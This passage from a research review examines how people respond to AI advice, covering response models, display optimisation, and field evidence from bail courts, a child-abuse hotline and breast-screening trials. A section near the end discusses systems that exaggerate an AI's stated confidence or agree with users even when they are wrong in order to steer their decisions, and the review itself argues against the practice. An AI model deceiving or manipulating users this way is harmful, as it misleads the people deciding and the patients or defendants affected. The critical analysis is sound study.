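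The clinicians were 52 points more accurate than the tool on the withheld conditions only because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong. If a real system handed them conditions on which the machine was right 58% of the time, the handover would be justified at their unaided accuracy of 62%, but not at their observed 55%. The uncertainty about that seven-point fall therefore matters more for a real system than it did in the experiment. There is stronger evidence for the rise in missed treatments, and a hospital that considers a missed pneumonia much worse than an unneeded course of antibiotics could be worse off with deferral even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

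## Models of how people respond to advice

A developer who plans to show people a machine's output has to predict how they will decide with a display they may never have used. Records of unaided work are enough to estimate only P(h | x). A response model estimates P(h | x, s), so it must predict how much a given display will change a given person's decisions.

### Moving part of the way

In the simplest response model, the person's final estimate is a weighted average of her own and the machine's:

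final estimate = (1 − w) · own estimate + w · machine's estimate.

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of pneumonia at 40% and then sees the machine's estimate of 80%. If w is 0.25, her final estimate is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50%, a quarter of the way from her own estimate to the machine's.

To measure w, a researcher asks a person for an estimate before and after she sees the machine's, then divides the distance she moved by the distance between her first estimate and the machine's. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that the decision sciences call this design the judge-advisor system. The researcher can also use these two original estimates to work out how well a perfect reasoner would have combined them, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses that result as its benchmark for reliance.

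A person can choose w poorly and still get most of the benefit of advice. If a person and a machine estimate a house price independently, with equally large errors, equal weights halve the variance of the error. Setting w = 0.25 cuts it by 37.5%, which is three quarters of the possible reduction. The person loses more of the benefit when the machine is much more accurate. If the machine's error variance is a ninth of the person's, w should be 0.9, and w = 0.25 gives less than half of the possible reduction.

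People often don't change their answers at all after receiving advice. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) collected answers from 246 people before and after advice. The tasks were dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes. People changed their answers after only 35% to 56% of recommendations, depending on the task. An average weight of 0.25 may therefore describe a group in which half the people ignore the advice and half move halfway towards it. In the pneumonia example, half the doctors would stay at 40% and half would move to 60%, while a model with a single weight would put them all at 50%. If doctors treat patients when their estimate is above 55%, half of them will give treatment, but the single-weight model predicts that none will.

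### The cost of checking

A busy person may accept advice because checking it takes effort. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models a user who either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the case herself. A correct decision scores 1, a wrong one scores −β, and solving the case herself subtracts λ for the effort. She is right with probability a when she solves it, and she takes the machine's stated confidence, p, as the probability that its recommendation is right.

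Accepting is then worth p − (1 − p)β on average, and solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. She accepts when

p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β).

With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, a radiologist who is right 90% of the time will accept any recommendation with at least 65% confidence. This is her best choice when her effort is counted as well as her errors, though an evaluator who counted only errors would call it over-reliance.

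A less accurate machine can make a better team for such a user, because its accuracy matters only on the cases she accepts. Keep the same costs but let her be always right, so that her threshold is 75%, and compare two calibrated machines:

| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 70% on every case | 85% on half, 50% on half |
| Machine's accuracy | 70% | 67.5% |
| Share of cases she accepts | none | half |
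| Team's accuracy | 100% | 92.5% |
| Average value after effort | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Unlike the first machine, the second saves her some work, but the team makes some errors as a result. The second team is better only because her time is valuable, and it is worse by the earlier definition of complementarity, which counts only errors.

Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected value on records of credit, reoffending and hospital deaths, and compared them with classifiers trained in the usual way. They modelled the user with the formula, so no people took part. For hospital deaths, a linear classifier trained this way raised the expected value from 0.694 to 0.760 and was only 0.4 points less accurate. But when they counted actual right and wrong decisions, the value fell from 0.800 to 0.765. It also fell on the other three real datasets, with both model types they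 tried.

The two scores differ in how they treat confidence. With β = 1, the expected score for a correct recommendation is 0.6 if the machine gave it 80% confidence and 0.98 if it gave it 99%. A user who accepts either recommendation scores 1. Training can therefore raise the expected score by making correct answers more confident, without making any more answers correct. On an artificial dataset designed to illustrate the idea, the actual value rose from 0.593 to 0.654, so the argument that accuracy is the wrong target is sound. But these experiments don't show a gain on real data.

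On one of the credit datasets, the new linear classifier had low confidence in all its predictions after training, which left every decision to the person. Bansal and colleagues interpret such results as a sign that some decisions are better made without a machine. On that dataset, the ordinary classifier had an expected value of 0.487, slightly below the 0.5 that a person who makes no mistakes achieves alone. But its actual value was 0.575, so a lender who withdrew it on this advice would have been worse off.

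### Advice that people follow only sometimes

Real users don't always accept recommendations when the formula predicts they should. Bansal and colleagues suggest using a probability of acceptance above the threshold instead of assuming that users always accept. If cases are independent and this probability doesn't depend on what is recommended, the best answer is still the best one to recommend, however rarely people accept it.

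When one decision affects the next, the best recommendation can depend on how likely the person is to follow later advice. Suppose treatment A cures 90% of patients if the doctor also follows the machine's advice at a follow-up visit, but only 20% if she doesn't. Treatment B cures 70% either way. If she follows the follow-up advice with probability q, treatment A cures a fraction 0.2 + 0.7q of patients, so the machine should recommend it only if q is above about 71%. A machine designed for doctors who always follow its advice would recommend A, and might harm the patients of doctors who don't.

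A recommendation can also affect how willing people are to follow the next one. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) assumes that a person keeps her own answer whenever she is confident. When she is unsure, she follows the machine with probability r, the share of her confident cases on which the machine agrees with her.

Suppose she is right on half of the cases she is unsure about. One machine is right on 90% of those cases but contradicts her on 40% of the cases she feels confident about, so r is 0.6 and she is right on 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% of the unsure cases. Another machine is right on only 80% of the unsure cases but contradicts her on 10% of the confident ones. She follows it more often, with r at 0.9, and is right on 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77% of the unsure cases.

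They propose training two models. One imitates the person and gives the advice where she is likely to be confident. The other gives it where she is likely to be unsure, and is trained to be as accurate as possible there. They report that this raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard model, in simulations and in a benchmark built from people's recorded accuracy and confidence. They did not test the advice on live users, and they assumed the link between agreement and trust rather than fitting it to data, so the gain depends on people behaving as the formula predicts.

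### Models fitted to behaviour

Most workplaces show the AI's advice together with the case, so nobody observes what the person would have decided alone. A radiologist whose answer matches the AI's may have followed its advice or already held the same opinion. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, built a model to separate these possibilities. In their experiment, sixty people classified distorted photographs into sixteen classes, with the AI's probabilities shown beside only some of the photographs.

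The unaided photographs give the chance θ that a particular person would classify a particular photograph correctly alone:

log(θ / (1 − θ)) = s · a − d,

where a is the person's ability, d is the photograph's difficulty, and s is how sharply the photograph separates able people from others. The model then assumes that she keeps her answer if the machine agrees with it, and switches to the machine's with probability α if it doesn't. Her final answer is correct with probability

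θ + (1 − θ)α if the machine is right, and θ(1 − α) if it is wrong.

If people like her get 60% of such photographs right alone and 80% with a correct recommendation, they adopted the recommendation on half of the 40% they would have missed, so α is 0.5.

If α is the same for every photograph and the person and machine make independent errors, the team's accuracy is (1 − α) times the person's plus α times the machine's. This is the weighted average again, so the team can't beat its better member. Complementarity requires people to switch more readily when the machine is more likely to be the one that is right. The fitted model allows for this by giving α a separate value for each combination of the person's confidence (three levels), the machine's confidence (four levels) and the machine used (three, of different accuracy).

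People switched to the machine's answer most when they were unsure and the machine was confident, and they followed more accurate machines more often. Tejeda and colleagues calculate that the average strategy ranked in or near the top 10% of all possible strategies. It is fairly easy to rank high in this comparison, because a random strategy is as likely to follow an unsure machine as a confident one.

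As a check on the model, another 75 people answered before seeing the machine's output, so their switching could be observed directly. The observed pattern had the same shape as the inferred one, with some differences in size. This is good evidence that the model recovers a real pattern, though participants learned the correct answer after each photograph, and few radiologists get feedback that quickly. In a conference abstract on the same approach, Boidot argues that the table of switching probabilities still needs refinement to explain some unexpected results.

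Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, built a model to predict whether a person will accept each AI recommendation. Their 245 participants each read 20 short profiles and judged whether the person in each earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI's recommendation was correct for 15 of the 20. The model assumes that a person is in one of three hidden states of trust, each with its own probability of accepting a recommendation. The probability of starting in each state depends on the person's background and the first profile, while later states depend on feedback as well as the task.

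When tested on people whose data had not been used to fit it, the model predicted individual decisions better than logistic regression, two more flexible machine-learning methods, an explicit formula for trust, and a cost-benefit model adapted from Wang, Lu and Yin (2022).

In the cost-benefit model, the person estimates the machine's accuracy c from its recent record, and compares what she would gain by accepting and by rejecting. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs λ, accepting is better by (1 + λ)(2c − 1), leaving out a correction for how people distort probabilities. She accepts with probability

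1 / (1 + e^(−δ(1 + λ)(2c − 1))),

where δ is her sensitivity to the difference. With c = 0.75 and δ = 2, she accepts 82% of the time if an error costs half as much as a right answer earns, and 95% if it costs twice as much. Higher stakes should therefore make people follow a fairly reliable machine more.

Li and colleagues contrast this calculating user with their own, whose trust is an emotion. Their comparison can't show which is closer to the truth, because only the trust model uses the profile and the person's background. The adapted model assigns the same probability to accepting a recommendation about a surgeon as to accepting one about a shop assistant, which would make its predictions worse even if people did calculate. Both models also count any final answer that matches the recommendation as an acceptance, so they partly predict the profiles for which people would have given the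 same answer anyway.

A model of the average person can fit a group well but predict its individual members poorly. If half of a hospital's doctors follow the AI's advice 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average model gives every doctor a 50% chance of following it, whatever she has done before. A model with two types also starts at 50% for a new doctor, but raises the figure to 82% after she follows the advice once. *Mix and Match* fits a mixture of this kind, in which each type of decision maker relies on the AI in its own way. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, model different forms of assistance as changes in the weight that people give to each piece of information. They report better predictions than several other models, and find that the effect of the same assistance varies with people's cognitive styles.

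People often keep their original answer after seeing advice, so Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted two small neural networks. The first predicts whether a person will change their answer, and the second predicts how far they will change it if they do. The inputs include the person's initial confidence, the machine's confidence, whether the person and the machine agree, and the person's age and sex. Given one answer that a new participant changed and one that they kept, the first network gives the changed answer the higher probability of change over 81% of the time. Measured only on answers that people changed, the second network has a typical error of about 12 percentage points of probability and explains 73% of the variation.

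### Choosing what to show

Once a developer can predict how people respond to a display, she can search for the display with the best predicted result. Vodrahalli and colleagues searched over ways of exaggerating the machine's confidence. Let A be the logarithm of the machine's odds for one of two answers, so that A is positive when it favours that answer. The person sees

1 / (1 + e^(−sign(A)(α|A| + β))),

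where α and β here are just two numbers that the developer chooses. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the machine's own probability. With α = 1 and β = 1, a probability of 60% appears as 80%, and 90% appears as 96%. The recommended answer never changes.

The researchers chose the values that gave the best results for simulated people, then tested them on new participants in the United States, about 50 for each of the four tasks. On nearly all the tasks, people who saw the exaggerated confidence improved more than those who saw the original figures. In Britain, where they repeated only the painting and city tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with exaggeration. Across both countries combined, the effect on accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

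The formula from Tejeda and colleagues helps explain when such exaggeration should work. If the extra switching is indiscriminate, raising the chance that a person switches to the machine's answer by 10 percentage points changes accuracy by a tenth of the gap between the machine's accuracy and the person's. On paintings, the machine was right 90% of the time and unaided people 64%, so accuracy would rise by 2.6 points. On sarcasm, the machine was right 78% of the time and people 73%, so it would rise by only half a point. Vodrahalli and colleagues found larger gains on paintings and cities. The same exaggeration would lower the accuracy of a person who is better than the machine.

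The "machine" was the average answer of earlier participants, with some noise added in the first round. The researchers told people in that round that it was right about 80% of the time. They removed the noise for the test, and the machine was then right on 90% of the paintings and 87% of the cities. If the instructions stayed the same, they understated the machine's accuracy on just those two tasks, and people had learned to trust it too little there. Part of the benefit of exaggeration may have come from correcting that understatement.

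A designer can also choose when to give advice. In the experiments with assistance, each display had a break-even point, such as 69% for Claude Sonnet's three answers. If the machine is calibrated, a simple policy is to show its advice only when its confidence is above that point. But people can also take withheld advice as a signal, and the clinicians who saw that their tool had withheld a score missed more treatments.

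An AI system can give people partial support with a decision. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* uses recorded interactions to choose which form of support to give. One option in this line of work is an explanation without a recommendation, so that people have to draw the conclusion themselves.

None of these choices strictly requires a theory of why people respond as they do. Suppose a trial randomly assigns displays and finds the following accuracies:

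| Machine's confidence | Person alone | Person with advice | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 73% | 60% |
| 95% | 75% | 90% | 95% |

If only accuracy matters, the hospital should give advice on the first kind of case and let the machine decide the second. This choice doesn't depend on whether people fell short of 95% because they distrusted the machine or because they were tired. Economists call a measured quantity that can replace a full model a *sufficient statistic*. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky take this approach to human-AI collaboration in a 2025 working paper, which Gao and colleagues cite. The averages are useless for a display that nobody has tried. They may also change once the hospital acts on them, because doctors who get advice only on uncertain cases may learn to treat getting advice as a warning.

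### Choosing everything at once

Gao and colleagues propose a system that chooses whether to consult a person, what to show her and how to combine her answer with the machine's. They call it an *omnimechanism* because one trained model has to serve many different goals. It learns from records of the case, the option used, the final answer and the truth.

Training starts by treating all outcomes as equally likely. An audit then compares the model's predicted average loss with the recorded average for a large set of policies and costs. Where the two differ too much, the training procedure shifts probability towards the outcomes the model underrated, and the audit runs again. After training, the model can still be wrong about individual patients, since only the averages for those policies have to match.

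To use the model, a hospital enters the cost of each kind of error and of a radiologist's time. The system calculates each option's expected loss for the current case and picks the option with the lowest, so the hospital doesn't have to retrain the model when the cost of a radiologist's time changes. Gao and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is close to the best one in the set they audit. The proof holds only if every option in the records had at least some fixed chance of being used on every kind of case. A hospital that has always shown its radiologists the machine's score, for example, can't learn from its records what they would do without it. Halving the minimum chance quadruples the number of records needed for the same guarantee.

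In the first test, the people were simulations fitted to the data of Vodrahalli and colleagues, who had already given a first answer. "Consulting" them meant showing them advice and asking again. With free consultation, the accuracies were:

| Policy | Paintings | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Always consult, true confidence | 76.8% | 72.2% |
| Always consult, altered confidence | 77.6% | 73.3% |
| Machine alone | 77.7% | 77.6% |
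| Best single policy for all cases | 77.7% | 79.2% |
| Omnimechanism, trained by the audits | 77.8% | 78.5% |
| Omnimechanism, neural network | 77.7% | 80.6% |

On paintings, the elaborate policies did almost no better than the machine alone. On sarcasm, the neural network gained three points with input from the person on only 10% of the cases, while the version trained using the audits did slightly worse than the best single policy.

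The second test used the recorded judgements of 159 radiologists instead of simulated people. The system could use the machine alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who saw the machine's output. Gao and colleagues scored each probability by how close it was to the truth, with 1 as the best score, and compared the system with the single option that scored best across two conditions combined. With no penalty for consulting a radiologist, the system scored 0.795 against that option's 0.771 for airspace opacity, and 0.768 against 0.743 for an abnormal heart or central chest outline.

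The second gain did not come from the radiologists. The system consulted a radiologist on 79% of the X-rays, but the machine alone also scored 0.768 on that condition. A hospital could have matched this gain by using the machine alone for that condition and assisted radiologists for the other. The gain on airspace opacity is more interesting, but the test set had only 65 X-rays.

The third test was on house prices, again with simulated responses to advice. The system cut the average error from 13.4% to 10.5% and requested a revised estimate in fewer than 3% of cases. When the penalty for a revision was set so high that the system never requested one, the error still fell to 10.6%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from choosing between the person's first estimate and two machine predictions, and almost none came from predicting how people would respond to advice.

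### New people, tasks and displays

The evidence that these models transfer is strongest for new people. Li and colleagues and Vodrahalli and colleagues both predicted the behaviour of participants they had left out of the fitting, and exaggerated confidence helped in a second country. The size of the effect was harder to predict than its direction. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points in the simulation and by 5.2 in Britain. The share of answers that people changed rose by 9 points in the simulation, 3 in the United States and 14 in Britain. The choice of tasks may explain some of this difference, since the British participants did only the two with the most accurate advice.

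There is much less evidence on new tasks. Vodrahalli and colleagues tested their model on the same four tasks they had fitted it to, and Li and colleagues used only income profiles. Both studied lay people, and Li and colleagues leave open whether their model would work for decisions that need specialist knowledge. Gao and colleagues also tried less accurate advice, but trained new models for each level of accuracy. Their system can adapt to new costs without retraining, but they haven't shown that it can adapt to a new machine.

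A model of overall accuracy can transfer to a new display even if a model of when people follow wrong advice does not. Tejeda and colleagues found similar final accuracy whether people saw the advice immediately or after giving their own answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* also found no change in overall performance when people did not see the advice from the start, although they over-relied on it less and under-relied on it more.

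Optimisation amplifies the effect of errors in the model. A developer who compares fifty displays and picks the one with the best forecast will tend to pick one whose forecast is too high, just as a developer with few judgements per group tends to overrate the people she defers to. Only a trial with new users will reveal the overestimate, and Vodrahalli and colleagues ran one but Gao and colleagues did not. All of these forecasts assume that people will keep responding as they did in the data, even after months with the new display. Only Li and colleagues' model and the trust formula they compared it with let trust change from case to case.

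### Is altered confidence deceptive?

Showing a user 80% when the machine's calibrated figure is 60% means giving her false information in order to influence her. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the machine can mislead the user in their experiments. They reply that they aimed to show why designers should model people, and that the method is not currently suitable for practical use. This is a fair defence of the experiment. However, they also argue that the method could be deployed given an accurate enough model of the user, and their defence doesn't settle whether such a display would then be acceptable in a hospital.

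The researchers' second defence of altering the displayed confidence is that it can work as a nudge. People are bad at interpreting probabilities, so someone who sees 70% may react as if it were 60%, and a higher figure might give her a more accurate belief than the true one would. This is the best argument for the practice, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the researchers measured people's answers and their confidence in them, not how reliable they thought the machine was. They also applied the same alteration to everyone, so anyone who had understood the original figures correctly was misinformed.

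The altered figure can also harm someone who uses it for a purpose the designer didn't plan for. The radiologist in the earlier example considers a missed pneumonia nine times as bad as a false alarm, so she acts on any probability above 10%. With α = 1 and β = 1, a true probability of 20% appears on her screen as 8%, and she will send home a patient she would have wanted to treat. The designer could choose the alteration with her costs in mind, as Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest for high-risk settings, but another radiologist who sees the same screen may weigh the errors differently.

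The benefit is probably too small to justify exaggerating the machine's confidence. Exaggeration helps most when the machine is much better than the person, but in that case letting the machine decide is an honest way to get more of its accuracy. In the simulations by Gao and colleagues, altered confidence gained about one point over true confidence on the sarcasm task, while using the machine alone gained more than five. If the law requires a person to decide so that the decision reflects her independent judgement, tricking her into agreeing with the machine defeats that purpose.

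A system can also adapt its figures to the user without falsifying them. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a proposal by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez to calibrate the machine with respect to the person's confidence. For example, the machine might give a group of patients a 30% probability of pneumonia, and a doctor who has felt their foreheads might record which of them she suspects have it. If 60% of those she suspects have pneumonia and 10% of the others do, the screen can show 60% for the first group and 10% for the second. Both figures are true for the patients concerned, and they include information that the doctor had and the machine didn't. However, she has to record her opinion first, which takes time.

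AI advice can mislead people without containing a false number. The two-model system of Amin, Yin and Khanna gives a confident person advice from a model trained to agree with her, including when she is wrong. In their theory this is harmless, because she would have kept her answer anyway. But a real doctor may mistake the agreement for an independent second opinion and cancel a test she would otherwise have ordered. Gao and colleagues warn that their own system could manipulate people's judgements, and they call for transparency and auditing. At a minimum, a hospital should tell its doctors how such a system chooses what they see, although nobody in these studies tested whether the benefits survive that disclosure.

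The table lists what each approach assumes about the person, what data it needs and where it is known to fail.

| Model | Main assumption | Data needed | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted advice | She moves a fixed share of the way to the machine's estimate | Estimates before and after advice | People often don't move at all |
| Rational user (Bansal and colleagues) | She believes the stated confidence and weighs it against the cost of effort | Her accuracy and the costs of errors and effort | Training for it lowered the actual value on all four real datasets |
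| Trust through agreement (Amin, Yin and Khanna) | When unsure, she follows a machine that agrees with her confident answers | Her answers and confidence | No test with live users |
| Hidden reliance (Tejeda and colleagues) | Her unaided ability stays the same when advice is on the screen | Aided and unaided answers to similar cases | Inferred switching rates differ somewhat in size from observed ones |
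| Hidden trust (Li and colleagues) | A few levels of trust determine acceptance | Sequences of decisions with immediate feedback | Can't separate following from agreeing |
| Two-stage response (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | She first decides whether to move, then how far | Answers and confidence before and after advice | Predicts the direction of effects better than their size |
| Sufficient statistic | Average results for each display stay the same after the policy changes | A trial of every display at each level of machine confidence | Can't predict the effect of an untried display |
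| Omnimechanism (Gao and colleagues) | Responses to each option stay as recorded | Records in which every option was used on every kind of case | Little or no gain over simple policies in several tests |

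## Evidence from courts, clinics and welfare agencies

Most people in the experiments described so far judged prepared cases whose answers the researchers already knew. A bail judge or a child-welfare screener decides about a real person, and the decision often determines whether anyone learns the right answer. Studies of working professionals must therefore account for missing outcomes as well as human behaviour.

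### The selective-labels problem

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss a court date or commit a new offence. Because the judge keeps the other 20 in jail, there is no record of what they would have done if released, which is known as the *selective-labels problem*.

An algorithm might also release 80 of these defendants, including 70 whom the judge released. If 9 of those 70 misbehaved, the algorithm's misconduct rate depends on how the other ten, whom the judge jailed, would have behaved if released. It could be anywhere from 9 in 80 (11%) to 19 in 80 (24%), while the judge's rate was 15%. The court's records therefore don't show whether the algorithm or the judge is better. It isn't safe to assume that the ten would have behaved like the average released defendant, because the judge may have had good reasons to detain them that aren't in the records.

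Outcomes are missing in other fields too. A welfare agency learns little about a family it decides not to investigate, and a screening clinic takes biopsies only from women it recalls. Researchers can work around this if something random affects the decisions, such as which judge hears a case or whether the case comes with a machine's advice.

### A randomised trial of risk scores

Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concluded that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Some of the best evidence comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or to demand cash bail. A scoring formula, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to rate the person's risks of missing court,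 committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests. The researchers gave the judge the assessment in a randomly chosen half of cases, so the study is an experiment on assistance. The first and last rows below are sums of their published figures.

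| | Judge without assessment | Judge with assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Gave a signature bond against it | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Demanded cash bail against it | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Demanded cash bail in total | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The assessment moved some decisions towards the recommendation, but in both directions, so the judge demanded cash bail about as often as before.

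Ben-Michael and colleagues had to deal with the selective labels to find out whether the decisions became more accurate. They count cash bail as a mistake if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond, which nobody can observe once the judge has demanded cash. But the random assignment makes the two halves comparable. Suppose that 80% of the people in each half would behave well on a signature bond. If 60% of all arrestees get one and behave well when the judge works alone, and 62% do when she has the assessment, then unnecessary cash bail must have fallen from 20% to 18%. If the true share were 85% instead of 80%, the fall would be from 25% to 23%. The trial can therefore measure the change in unnecessary cash bail without measuring its level.

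None of the changes in the judge's error rates was statistically significant, and the estimates were fairly precise. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis, also found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on arrestees' later behaviour. It did find tentative signs that the assessment led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated as risky.

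Both analyses use interim data, and the 2024 one covers about 40% of the cases in the trial. They may also understate the assessment's effect, because a judge who sees it in half of her cases may learn from it and apply the same reasoning to the other half. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, and restrict the analysis to first arrests to make the assumption more believable.

The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate the best and worst results it might have had. Even in the best case, following the formula would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did, and the difference was especially large for non-white arrestees. If both kinds of error count equally, the formula was clearly less accurate than the judge at predicting new violent crime. For missed court dates, the judge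 did clearly better only if unnecessary bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as a missed appearance.

This doesn't show that the judge is better at predicting who is dangerous, because the formula recommended cash bail more often, in about 36% of cases compared with the judge's 25%. Suppose 5% of arrestees would commit a violent crime if released on a signature bond. A formula that ranked everyone's risk perfectly but recommended cash bail for 36% would still be wrong about 31% of arrestees. A judge who picked 25% at random would be wrong about 27.5%, and so would do better on this measure despite having no skill. The comparison is still useful to a county considering adopting the formula's recommendations as they stand, but the county could also just raise the formula's threshold for recommending cash bail.

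Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same information to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's, with many more unnecessary demands for bail. The same objection applies, and newer models might do better.

They then found that the best rule was to show the judge the assessment only when the risk ratings were fairly high and the formula had flagged a risk of violence. This would lower her error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it, a small gain for a system that a county has to build and maintain.

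### Judges who override the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, which removes the difference in harshness. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, the algorithm releases the 85% with the lowest risk scores. Any difference in misconduct then comes from which defendants each of them releases.

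One study covered 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. All the judges saw an algorithm's scores and its recommendation. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

The court's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants, although nobody randomised the advice. If a judge released everyone below some risk score, we could observe the misconduct rate for that whole group. Few judges are quite that lenient, so Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. For all defendants, this gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%. They repeated this for groups with different maximum risk scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release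 rate they needed.

Under the extrapolation, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, with a standard error of about 6 points. This split depends heavily on the extrapolation. Without it, the detained defendants might all have behaved well or all have misbehaved, and the share of judges doing worse could be anything from 0% to 98%. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second, so the differences between judges were fairly stable.

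Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but this finding is less secure. Among released defendants, 15.9% misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those detained would have misbehaved, and so that the judges detained safer people than they released. That is possible, but the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and if the true figure were two points higher, the detained defendants would have been more dangerous than the released ones. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share may not be a majority.

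The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and then assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Different goals don't seem to explain the gap either. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes or weighted each offence by its cost to society. The *Review of Economic Studies* version of the paper reports the same 90% and 10%.

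The average judge and the algorithm together therefore did worse than the algorithm alone, so they did not achieve complementarity. The study can't show whether the algorithm helped the judges, because every judge had the scores and nobody measured how they would have decided without them.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A tool shows them a risk score based on county records. For a time, a fault fed the tool wrong values for some of these records, so the score was sometimes too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the screeners saw with the scores they should have seen.

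The screeners changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This looks like the opposite of what happened in the laboratory experiments where wrong verdicts made people less accurate.

The contrast is smaller than it seems, because the fact-checkers who saw the machine's verdicts also agreed with it less often when it was wrong, yet did much worse on those cases than people who had no help. Anyone who uses some judgement of their own will agree less often with wrong recommendations. Researchers could tell whether the wrong scores made the screeners' decisions worse only if they knew how the screeners would have handled the same calls at the same time without a score.

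Still, the screeners had advantages that the laboratory participants lacked. The most important was probably the kind of error they faced. A model's ordinary mistakes tend to fall on confusing cases, which people also get wrong, but a data fault can produce an absurd score for an easy case. If a family with no previous reports has one of the highest scores in the county, an experienced screener can see that something is wrong, though she may be no better than anyone else at spotting a plausible mistake.

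She also has two advantages that a crowdworker checking an unfamiliar fact lacks. She knows what the caller alleged, which is hidden from the tool because it relies on administrative records, and she made these decisions for a living before the tool was introduced.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, adds that precision rose after the agency introduced the tool, meaning that a larger share of the families screeners chose to investigate went on to receive services. The report takes this as a sign that people and the tool together did better than either alone, but the evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Comparing two periods can't separate the tool's effect from other changes at the agency. Precision also leaves out the children in cases that nobody investigated, so a hotline can raise it by investigating only the most obvious cases.

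### Sorting mammograms and marking them

Breast screening has better outcome data than the courts, because a cancer that radiologists miss is usually found later, whereas no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. The AI system scored the risk of each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk examinations, marks on suspicious areas. Clinics found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with standard screening, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

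Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily a benefit. The researchers therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which appear between screenings. In the final results, published in 2026, there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the machine and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that machine-supported screening was not substantially worse, and it did. Screening with the machine caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and cleared the same share of healthy women.

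The trial tested the sorting, the scores and the marks as one package. Sorting alone seems unlikely to explain the extra cancers found, since its direct effect was to leave most women's mammograms with only one reader. The scores and marks are a more plausible explanation, but sorting may also have helped indirectly. A radiologist who knows that a pile of mammograms contains most of the cancers may search it more carefully, much as people judging wildlife photographs did better when they knew that the machine had deferred. A trial could separate these effects by sorting some women's mammograms without showing radiologists the scores or marks.

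The German PRAIM study, which covered about 463,000 women at twelve screening sites, offers a partial answer because two radiologists still read every examination. The software labelled many low-risk examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" feature showed her the area and prompted her to look again. Clinics found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women with it.

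The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses among the 260,739 women in the group with the software, or about 0.8 per 1,000. In total, that group had 1.0 more cancers detected per 1,000 women than the other group. The safety net, which pointed to a specific place after the radiologist had formed an opinion, may therefore account for most of the gain, although the second radiologist would probably have caught some of these cancers anyway.

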